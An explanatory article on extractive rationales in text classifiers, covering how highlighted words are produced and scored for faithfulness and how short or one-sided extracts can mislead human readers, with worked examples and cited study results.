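# How explanations made of a few words can mislead people about a text and about a model's reasoning

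## What is an explanation made of a few words from the input?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a review as positive or negative, or a claim as supported or refuted by the evidence. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and a person can't read the reason for an answer from their internal numbers. Many systems therefore show a small part of the text next to the answer and present it as the explanation. Researchers call this part the rationale.

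Here is a short product review, made up for illustration:

> The kettle is beautiful and boils in two minutes. The handle came off in the first week, and the shop refused to take it back.

Suppose a classifier gives the class "negative" a probability of 0.92 for a 25-word text, and the screen shows three of those words, "handle came off", as the explanation. Those three words are the rationale.

Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, trace the use of rationales in language processing to 2007, when Omar Zaidan and colleagues used words marked by human annotators to make a classifier more accurate. Explaining the classifier was not the main aim. The survey separates extractive rationales, which copy words from the input, from abstractive ones, which a model writes as new text. Only extractive rationales can be checked word for word against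 the input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer the term "highlight", because "rationale" implies a human intention behind the selection that the model may not have.

### Where the words come from

Three kinds of system produce rationales, and the same three words on a screen could have come from any of them.

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the full text and chooses the rationale, and a predictor makes the prediction from the rationale alone. For the kettle review, the predictor would receive "handle came off" with every other word, including "beautiful", blanked out. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, still build models this way. They replace the numerical representation of every unselected word with zeros, and say this guarantees that the rationale contains the words the prediction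 used.

Other methods leave the classifier as it is. The classifier reads everything and predicts, and a separate procedure then gives each word a score for its importance. According to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, highlights now typically come from such after-the-fact methods, which work without any change to the classifier. The methods get their scores in quite different ways:

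- deleting, masking or replacing a word and measuring how far the output moves;
- computing gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's numerical representation;
- fitting a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, as the tool LIME does;
- averaging a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words (Shapley methods);
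- reading off attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word.

To turn a list of word scores into a rationale, somebody has to decide where to cut the list off. For *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) kept as many top-scoring words as human annotators had marked on average in the same dataset. In the kettle review, "handle", "refused" and "beautiful" might all get high scores, and the cut-off would determine which of them the reader sees.

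The newest way to get such an explanation is to ask a language model to quote the important words. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave several models pairs of sentences such as "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", which contradict each other. Human annotators had marked "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo listed "children" and "ten", and the smaller Llama-3-8B listed "children" and "playing", which leaves out the contradiction. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the model ends its answer with a line that lists pieces of the supplied information as having influenced it, and the user sees only the answer and that line.

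Some designs fall between these types. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train one model that classifies the unaltered text and scores its words in the same pass, so the rationale does not determine the prediction.

### How a selector learns what to pass on

The select-then-predict design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", whereas DeYoung and colleagues use "encoder" for the selector. During training, the system learns from only the texts and the correct answers, with no labels showing which words to select.

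1. The selector reads the text and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. The system draws a yes or no for each word from those probabilities. Write zₜ = 1 if word t is in and zₜ = 0 if it is out.
3. The predictor receives the selected words and predicts a rating.
4. The system computes a cost and adjusts both parts to lower it.

The cost for one text is

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

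The squared term is the prediction loss, which is large when the selected words lead to a wrong rating. The λ₁ term counts the selected words. The λ₂ term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it penalises scattered selections. The phrase "handle came off" has three words and two switches, while the separate words "beautiful", "handle" and "refused" have six switches. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their experiments on beer reviews, which makes the penalty 7λ₁ for the phrase and 15λ₁ for the separate words. The separate words therefore give a lower total only if they reduce the prediction loss by more than 8λ₁ compared with the phrase.

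Ordinary neural network training relies on gradients, which a yes-or-no choice does not provide. Lei and colleagues instead drew a few selections at random, computed the loss for each, and shifted the selector's probabilities towards those with lower loss. This kind of training is fragile. Dai and Goebel describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which the selector depends on the predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on.

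The beer reviews averaged 145 words and carried separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had labelled each sentence in about a thousand of them with the aspect it described. When the system selected 14% of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a comparison model based on attention weights and 38.3% for an older linear classifier. These results are good evidence that the selector found the right topic, but they do not measure whether someone who read only the selected words would understand what the reviewer thought.

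Why keep rationales short at all? Part of the reason is logical: without a penalty on length, the selector could pass on the entire text, which would be ideal for prediction and would explain nothing. Another part is that long texts contain clutter. On a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, Lei and colleagues used rationales to search for similar questions. With 11.6% of the words, the search scored 54.6 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, against 53.0 for the full body of the question. (The comparison flatters the selector somewhat, since it could also pick words from the titles, and the titles alone scored 60.0.)

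Lei and colleagues wrote that they would "assume that a short selection is interpretable", and focused on making it sufficient for prediction. Later designers kept the assumption and sometimes lost accuracy as a result. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that reached 84.0% accuracy on less than half of the text, compared with 91.0% on the full text. Dai and Goebel still aim for short selections. On movie reviews, they replace the simple word count with a penalty on the squared distance from a target length, which they set at 10% of the text, or about 26 word-pieces out of 256.

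### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing the two, at a time when many papers measured one but claimed to show the other. "Handle came off" is a plausible reason for calling the kettle review negative because most people would give the same reason. Whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the classifier, which we can't determine from the words alone.

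Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. An explanation can therefore help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

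The distinction matters most for language models that explain their own answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They point out that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, with no access to a record of how it produced that answer.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

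The usual stand-in for plausibility is agreement with words that human annotators have marked. For faithfulness, researchers intervene on the text and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues gave the two standard measures their current form. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. Then

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text with the rationale removed)

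For the kettle review, suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.92 on the full text, 0.90 on "handle came off" alone, and 0.40 when those three words are removed. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. Both are good results, because the scales run in opposite directions. A sufficiency score near zero means that the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text, while a high comprehensiveness score means that removing the rationale lowers the probability a lot. With only two classes, 0.40 for "negative" means that the classifier now predicts "positive". Either score can fall below zero if the model is more confident in its original prediction on the altered text.

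The two measures test different things. If the remaining words had still given 0.91, comprehensiveness would have dropped to 0.01, and the three words would have been enough for the answer but not necessary for it.

For methods that score every word, the result depends on the cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In their figures for movie reviews, the method that scored higher on plausibility scored lower on faithfulness. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest weakened the prediction more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for words ranked at random. Sun cautions that such scores are rough tests, partly because a text with words removed is unlike the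 model's usual input.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the measures to select-then-predict models, which they regarded as faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the rationale. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) makes the same claim in its title. The claim is true of the predictor, but the selector reads the whole text, and the guarantee does not cover its reasons for choosing one phrase over another.

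### What the reader sees and what the reader concludes

A rationale can reach a person in two forms. An extract-only display shows the rationale and hides the rest of the text:

> … handle came off …

In-context highlighting shows the whole text with the rationale marked in it:

> The kettle is beautiful and boils in two minutes. The **handle came off** in the first week, and the shop refused to take it back.

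Researchers either mark the chosen words, called the rationale, in the full text or show them with the other words hidden. Lei and colleagues printed a beer review in full with the rationale in bold. Shen and colleagues replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length so that participants could not tell how long the review was. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, researchers prepared both full cases with the rationales marked and documents that contained only the rationales. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues have a language model repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, and software then turns the tags into coloured highlights.

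The display is chosen separately from the model, so the text a person sees can differ from the text the model uses. Lei and colleagues' predictor used only the bold words, but anyone looking at the printed review could read all of it. With a scoring method and a display that shows only the extract, the person sees less than the classifier processes, which in the kettle example is three words out of 25.

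Someone who sees "handle came off" beside the label "negative" is likely to infer both that the text is a complaint about a broken kettle and that the model answered "negative" because of the handle. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar ambiguity in their work on social attribution, meaning the intentions people read into a model's behaviour. A user may take a highlight for a summary the model made before deciding, or for an attempt to justify a decision it had already made.

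Either inference can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose another classifier labels the kettle review positive because of the word "beautiful". An extract-only display of "beautiful" gives the model's reason correctly but leaves the reader believing that the customer was pleased. Now suppose the review also names the shop, and the classifier has learned in training that reviews naming this shop are mostly negative. "Handle came off" still gives a fair idea of the complaint, but the shop's name decided the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* names both parts of this mistake. An omission error leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution error lists something that did not.

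Reading the review is enough to tell whether "beautiful" misrepresents the customer, but someone has to change the shop's name and run the classifier again to tell whether the name decided the answer.

Shen and colleagues asked people to judge movie reviews from rationales of various lengths. The rationales left out 50% to 90% of the words in a review, and they warned in their ethics section that such omissions "could convey information incorrectly or mislead users". They wanted anyone who uses rationales in a real application to tell users about this risk.

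## Can a few words give a wrong idea of the whole text?

An extract can mislead even when every word is copied correctly. In 1995 the critic Owen Gleiberman gave the thriller *Se7en* a B minus, but the film's advertising quoted him as writing "a small masterpiece", a phrase he had used only for the opening credits. The advertisers chose those words to sell tickets. A selector can mislead in the same way without any such motive, because its training objective does not measure what a person will understand.

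### What goes missing

Here are some made-up remarks about kettles, with an exact extract from each.

| Full text | Extract | What the extract leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| I would not call it noisy. | noisy | the negation |
| My brother says it is useless, but I use it every day. | it is useless | the speaker |
| The old model leaked, and this one doesn't. | leaked | the subject |
| It leaks if you fill it above the line. | It leaks | the condition |
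| It was slow until I descaled it in March. | It was slow | the date |
| It boils in two minutes. The handle came off in the first week. | It boils in two minutes | the evidence on the other side |

Shen and colleagues report a real case of a lost negation in a collection of movie-review sentences. A selector that kept 20% of the text picked the word "life-affirming" and dropped the "not" in front of it. The predictor answered "positive", which was the correct label for the review. Someone who saw only "life-affirming" would have guessed the label correctly but misunderstood what the reviewer thought of the film. Shen and colleagues trace the error to selectors that choose each word without regard to its neighbours.

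Stanford NLP, the research group behind that collection, gives this example on its demonstration page, *Sentiment Analysis*: "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." Older programs added up points for single words and could mistake such a sentence for praise, so the group built a model that works out the meaning of whole sentences. But if a display shows only the extracts "funny" and "witty", the reader will mistake the sentence for praise even when the model has classified it correctly.

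An extract can leave out who a sentence is about. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives a simple example in which the source text is "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." and the extract is "He eats an apple." The extract is true of John but false of Jack, and the reader can't tell which of them "he" is.

For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, an expert read machine-made extracts from human rights cases and found subjects and dates missing. One piece was "stated that, based", without showing who had made the statement. Others gave the day of the month but not the month or the event. In a case about the right to a fair trial, the reader needs to know what happened in what order. The expert also noticed that critical terms sometimes came just before or after the selected words.

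Extracts can lose a connection that the text makes, and they can also create a false one. Zhang and colleagues describe a news article about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. One system's summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died cleaning the mountain. In the article, they had died while trying to reach the summit.

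To find out how common such problems are, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,600 summaries of news articles. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles by copying sentences or clauses from them. Two annotators checked every summary against its article. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%:

- In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" had nothing clear to refer to.
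- In 10.7%, a sentence or clause lacked the context it needed, for example because it opened with "but" and the earlier half of the contrast was missing.
- In 3.9%, a word such as "that" pointed to the wrong person or thing.
- In 1.1%, the summary joined two statements that did not belong together.
- In 4.9%, the selection gave a wrong impression in some other way.

The last figure depends heavily on who is judging. It covers the 79 summaries that both annotators called misleading, but 149 were called misleading by at least one. One summary, about an eating contest, could leave readers believing that football players and professional wrestlers had won it.

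The system that copied the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, because those sentences usually follow on from one another. The two systems that caused the most problems used a human-written summary as a guide and picked the passages that overlapped with it best. Choosing the most important content therefore did not protect readers from being misled. All of these systems date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. They also copied whole sentences or clauses. A rationale of three or four scattered words keeps less of the grammar that shows who did what, so it may well mislead more often, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

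### How many words does a reader need?

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of short rationales. They built a select-then-predict model, LimitedInk, that can base its prediction on any chosen share of a text's words. It considers neighbouring words and favours connected phrases, so it should avoid some of the cruder selections. They produced five rationales for each of 100 movie reviews that the model had classified correctly, using 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words.

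People usually guess better when they see more text, whatever the text is. Shen and colleagues therefore made a second set of extracts by picking words at random, matching the model's rationales in number of words and roughly in number of separate pieces. If the model's choice of words helps readers, they should guess better from its rationales than from the random extracts.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw only the extract, guessed whether the full review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody saw the same review twice, because someone who saw extracts of different lengths could have pieced the review together. 110 workers completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments, each covering five reviews, for a total of about 5,800 guesses.

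When people saw only 10% of a text's words, they guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61 from LimitedInk's rationales and 0.63 from random words. This doesn't show that random words are better, because the difference is small and the significance test that Shen and colleagues report (p = 0.02) compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. But the model's selection gave readers no help at that length and did not make them more confident.

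Longer rationales did help, mainly with negative reviews. With 30% of the words, people recognised 76% of the negative reviews from LimitedInk's selection and 61% from random words. For positive reviews, the figure was 78% either way. With 50% of the words, they recognised 78% of the negative reviews from LimitedInk's selection and 63% from random words, and 84% of the positive reviews either way. This is probably because negative reviews often contain some praise, so random words can easily miss the complaint.

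The gains from adding words levelled off at around 40% of the text. On the same dataset, most earlier researchers had kept between 10% and 30%.

This result may not hold for other texts or models, since the study used only one dataset and one model. It also left out every review that the model got wrong, where a rationale could mislead people most because it would consist of words that favour the wrong label. Guessing "positive" or "negative" is also an easy test of understanding. A participant who saw "life-affirming" without its "not" and guessed "positive" would have been marked correct despite misunderstanding that phrase. So 40% is not a safe length in general. An extract with 95% of a contract's words could still leave out the one exception that matters.

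### One sentence in favour of a wrong answer

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when a system picks text to support an answer, whether or not the answer is right. It used RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese school students. Each question has a passage and four possible answers, and teachers wrote the three wrong ones to be plausible.

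The experiment needs two kinds of program. One is a question-answering model, called the judge, which gives each possible answer a probability. The other is an "evidence agent", which gets one answer to defend and looks for the sentence in the passage that does most for it:

chosen sentence = the sentence s with the highest p(assigned answer | s, question, answer options)

Here p is the judge's probability when it receives only that sentence instead of the passage. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge, while others had learned to predict its reaction.

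Perez and colleagues then replaced the judge with people. For each of 100 questions, people saw the question, the four answers and one sentence that an agent had picked to support its assigned answer. Five people responded for each combination of question and assigned answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that matched the assigned answer.

| What people saw | Assigned answer was right | Assigned answer was wrong |
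|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence picked by the most persuasive agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by human annotators | 75.1% | 30.4% |

A single accurate quotation from the passage roughly doubled how often people chose a particular wrong answer. Human annotators given the same task picked sentences with almost the same effect, so the result does not depend on a quirk of the software agent. On DREAM, a similar test that uses dialogues and offers three possible answers, sentences picked by the agent raised the figure from 28.4% to 36.3%.

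People who saw only the best sentence for a wrong answer still resisted that answer in about 69% of responses. Right answers were also much easier for the agents to support. And a sentence that persuades the judge model may not persuade a person. Agents that tried every sentence on one judge got people to choose wrong answers 28.4% of the time, less often than agents that had learned to predict that judge. Perez and colleagues suspect that trying every sentence turns up some that exploit quirks of the judge but give a human reader no evidence.

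One of the study's passages is about fire, and the question asks what causes many big fires. The correct answer is people's carelessness, which the passage states explicitly. The passage also mentions cigarettes, dry grass, and that a fire can sometimes start on its own. An agent found a sentence to support each of the four answers. People who saw only one of these sentences chose the answer it supported, while people who saw all four chose carelessness.

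Most rationales resemble the single sentence, because they consist of the words that favour the model's prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the reader is in much the same position as someone who has seen only the best sentence for a wrong answer. However, the people in this experiment did not see a model's prediction, and seeing one might have pushed them further towards the wrong answer or made them more suspicious.

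When short extracts covered every answer, people answered most questions correctly and scored about nine percentage points lower than people who had the full passage. In this version of the experiment, the agents for all the answers contributed sentences to one extract, which averaged 3.3 of the passage's 18.2 sentences, or about 20% of the text. With the best agents, people answered 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for people who had the full passage and 52.5% for people who had no passage. On DREAM, the best figure was 83.8%, compared with 93.0% for the full passage.

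### Is the problem brevity or one-sided selection?

Both do harm, and in different ways. Very short extracts leave readers guessing, while one-sided extracts can make them confident of the wrong thing.

The two experiments by Perez and colleagues can't separate the causes, because people who saw evidence for every answer also saw about three times as much text. A comparison among extracts of similar length is more useful. When human annotators picked sentences without arguing for any answer, accuracy on RACE was 73.5%, almost exactly what the best agents achieved with evidence for all four answers. When software picked the sentences most similar to the question, accuracy was just under 70%. With the opening sentences of the passage, it was 61.8%, about 20 points lower than with the full passage. Nobody had chosen those sentences to favour an answer, so accuracy fell only because they were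 short and often irrelevant.

The best evidence on the effect of slant at a fixed length comes from psychology. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

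In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. The two shortened versions contained the same number of arguments, so the gap of 65 percentage points comes from which arguments they contained.

The readers of the shortened versions did not notice that anything was missing. They rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected these first opinions to persist even after people read the other side's arguments, but the data did not support this, and confidence fell slightly.

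A display that shows only extracts may create a weaker illusion than the articles in the school experiment did. Those articles looked complete, whereas readers who see dots between phrases can at least tell that something is missing, though not whether it would change their minds.

The human rights cases show that the choice of words can matter more than the total length. Two software methods picked extracts from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A legal expert read only the extracts and judged whether they supported that outcome and whether they were sufficient to reach it. The extracts from the first method failed both tests in nine cases, and those from the second failed both in seven. Another expert had marked passages in the same cases by hand. These passages totalled 3,959 word-pieces, fewer than the 5,183 from the second method, yet the first expert found them far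 more sufficient. The second expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, about 44 word-pieces at a time, while the software chose about 31 at a time.

The test was small, with only ten cases and one reader. The favourable result for the human extracts also needs qualifying, because they were one-sided by design. The expert who marked the passages knew that the court had found a violation and had to pick the facts that supported it. A reader who finds such an extract sufficient has learned that there is an argument for the outcome, but nothing about how the government could reply.

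### What people pick when they choose the words

If software cuts texts badly, would people do better? In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) asked 332 people to label the same ten movie reviews as positive or negative, then mark the words that supported their choice. The instructions and the version of the marking tool varied between groups.

The participants nearly always agreed on the label. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 1.0 for six of the ten reviews and at least 0.8 for the rest. They agreed much less on which words to mark, scoring only around 0.3 even among people who had the same instructions and the same tool. Almost everyone marked the same few words, such as "worst", but their other choices differed, most of all in long reviews and in reviews that mainly retold the plot.

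Participants also differed in how much of the text they marked. The typical participant marked about 12% of the words, but in one group a quarter marked less than 8.8% and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

The tool made more difference than the instructions. In the standard version, people could drag the mouse across a phrase to mark it. When Sullivan and colleagues removed dragging, so that people had to click every word, the typical share of marked words fell from 14.2% to 5.7%, and people mostly dropped context. One review contained the phrase "worst movie I have seen". With dragging, nine of 18 people marked the whole phrase. Without it, three of 18 did, and eight marked only "worst movie". In a third group, which also had no dragging and was told to mark "words" instead of "words and phrases", only one person marked the whole phrase. The same reviewer joked that you would watch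 the film only after every other film on earth had been destroyed. Most people who had to click word by word marked only the last word of that sentence, "destroyed", which on its own could just as well describe a scene in the film.

Some groups also had to mark any words that pointed towards the opposite label. They marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the text for that label, compared with 10.3% to 12.9% for the label they had chosen. That is about one word against their choice for every three that supported it. An ordinary rationale leaves out the words against, which is the last kind of loss in the table of kettle remarks.

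In this second task, too, people marked words without the negation that changed their meaning. Where a review described a story as "not very interesting", 12 or 13 people in a group of 18 marked the full phrase as negative, but two or three marked "interesting" on its own as evidence for a positive review. Others marked "happy ending" as positive where the reviewer had written that the film avoided one. In two of the groups, more than 70% of participants used the same word as evidence for both sides at least once. The participants had all read the full review and knew what it meant, so the fragments could not mislead them, but they could mislead a reader who sees only the fragments.

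The study covers ten hand-picked reviews and one task, and people may agree more closely when the evidence is a plain fact, such as a date or a dose. Still, it weakens the idea that every text has one correct set of key words that a system could learn to find. The software experiments in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly suggest that a rationale's usefulness depends on the task and on the model or person using it.

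The marking tool can also affect the length of rationales in a benchmark such as ERASER, which goes by the annotators' average.

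## If the model gives the same answer from a few words, did those words cause it?

Suppose a classifier labels the kettle review negative, and still labels it negative when given only "handle came off". This shows that those three words are enough to produce the answer, but not that they decided it for the whole review. Other words in the review may be enough too, and the classifier may treat a three-word fragment quite differently from a whole review.

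### A classifier with a known rule

The gap is easiest to see in a classifier whose rule we know. The made-up classifier here answers "positive" if a text contains "excellent" or "superb" and does not contain "not". Otherwise it answers "negative".

| What the classifier receives | Answer |
|---|---|
| excellent cast, superb score | positive |
| excellent | positive |
| superb | positive |
| cast, superb score | positive |
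| cast, score | negative |
| excellent cast, superb score, not long | negative |

If the classifier always gives its answer a probability of 1, the rationale "excellent" has a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 1 − 1 = 0, which is the worst possible here. The same is true of "superb". A rationale must include both words to score well on both measures, because the probability of "positive" falls from 1 to 0 only when both are removed.

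Deleting either "excellent" or "superb" alone would leave the answer the same, but it would be strange to say that neither word had anything to do with it. Experiments on the text can't show which word caused the answer. One programmer might write the rule so that the program looks for "excellent" first and tries "superb" only if that fails, and another might reverse the order. The two programs give the same answer to every possible text, so nobody could tell them apart by deleting or adding words.

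The answer also depended on the absence of "not", which a display of highlighted words can't show. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) would include the words next to "good" in the rationale even when none of them is "not", because the model needs those words to establish that "good" isn't negated.

### Several rationales can each be enough

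Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a method that looks for several separate rationales in the same text:

1. Set a threshold that the model's output has to reach for the decision in question.
2. Mask the words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the output least, until none are left.
3. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stop when the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form a "sufficient input subset".
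4. Set that subset aside and repeat the procedure on the rest of the text, until the remaining words can no longer reach the threshold.

For "excellent cast, superb score", the method returns "excellent" and "superb" as two separate subsets. If the rule had required both words, the method would have returned one subset containing both.

Carter and colleagues studied a beer review that a neural network had rated highly for aroma. They found three non-overlapping sets of words in it, each enough on its own to produce the high rating. If an interface had shown only one set, a user could have crossed out every word in it and the rating would still have been high.

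Two models can also reach the same decision from different words. When Carter and colleagues trained a second type of network on the beer reviews, a subset of words that was enough for one network was typically not enough for the other. For some reviews, the second network predicted a good aroma from only "delicious" or "very nice", which could equally describe the taste.

Large language models can also produce the same or nearly the same output from many different prompts. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) starts from this observation and suggests looking for short prompts to learn which information a model relies on most. But a short prompt that reproduces an answer shows only that its words are enough to produce it. Given the full prompt, the model may have relied on something else.

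### A word can matter even if removing it changes nothing

A low comprehensiveness score does not show that the model ignored the words in question. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains that if either of two inputs is enough for the answer, whichever one the researcher removes first will look useless.

*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) accounts for this problem when studying the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. If deleting a step has almost no effect, the paper treats the step as redundant on its own, but recognizes that the model may still have used it. The paper also tests groups of steps, and it distinguishes between keeping the final answer and keeping the probabilities of all possible answers. If the probability of "negative"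 for the kettle review fell from 0.92 to 0.55, the model would give the same answer with much less confidence.

A search for the shortest sufficient rationale stops at "excellent". To catch all the evidence, Brinner and Zarrieß add the condition that the leftover text must no longer support the prediction, which would force the search to include "superb". In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure soundness and completeness separately. Soundness is the degree to which the marked features are predictive, and completeness is how well the marks cover all the predictive features. "Excellent" on its own is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out "superb".

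### How little a model can need

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs as far as they would go. Their procedure, input reduction, removes one of the least important words, checks that the model's answer is still the same, and repeats. They tried it on three tasks:

- In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. Feng and colleagues shortened the question and left the passage alone.
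- In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. They shortened the question here too.
- In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened the second sentence.

One SQuAD passage describes how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

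Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of people worked on the originals and another on the shortened versions. The examples had been shortened in a way that kept the model's answers the same.

| Task | Average words left | Human score on originals (%) | Human score on shortened versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
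| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 1.5 (all SNLI pairs) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, sentences contradict | 1.5 (all SNLI pairs) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.5 (all SNLI pairs) | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The score for "neither" hardly changed, perhaps because people tend to choose that answer when they have little information. In a further test, people saw the original next to two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random. They preferred the input reduction version 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

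The word "did" is not a plausible cause of the model's answer, "Colorado Springs experiments". The model still had the passage, which probably suggested that answer strongly whatever the question was. In another example, a passage says where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first, because the model's confidence barely depended on it. Without that word, a person could not know which team the question was about, but the model kept giving the right answer with about 90% confidence until only a few words were left.

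Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method, because training had never taught it to be uncertain about questions that make no sense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same. The reduced inputs grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI, and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA, but they were still only a few words long.

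Image classifiers can be accurate with an even smaller part of the input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and birds. They kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a classifier and blanked out the rest. One classifier got 92.5% right on both the full pictures and the nearly blank ones. When the 5% was chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the nearly blank pictures got 19.2% right, although people recognise about 94% of the originals.

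Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which happens when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the pixels that were enough for the classifier to answer "pizza" showed mainly the shape of the plate and the table, and the pixels that were enough for "traffic light" showed sky.

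### Are cut-down inputs a fair test?

Text classifiers usually learn from complete texts, so a model's answer to "did" or "handle came off" may be poor evidence of how it handles normal text. Many researchers have objected to deletion tests for this reason. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree with the objection but reject the usual argument for it, which is that when confidence falls, we can't tell whether the cause was the lost information or the strange input. They reply that for one particular trained model there aren't two causes to separate, because the researcher changed the words and that changed the output, and that a model trained on such fragments would be a different model.

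Their own argument is that people expect highlighted words to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an input unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on chance factors, such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose a model learns to judge single words as positive or negative, and a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every score then depends on the model's output for that symbol, which the data did not determine because the symbol never appeared in training.

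Hase and colleagues therefore added a copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, picked at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets but made the models much better at handling missing words.

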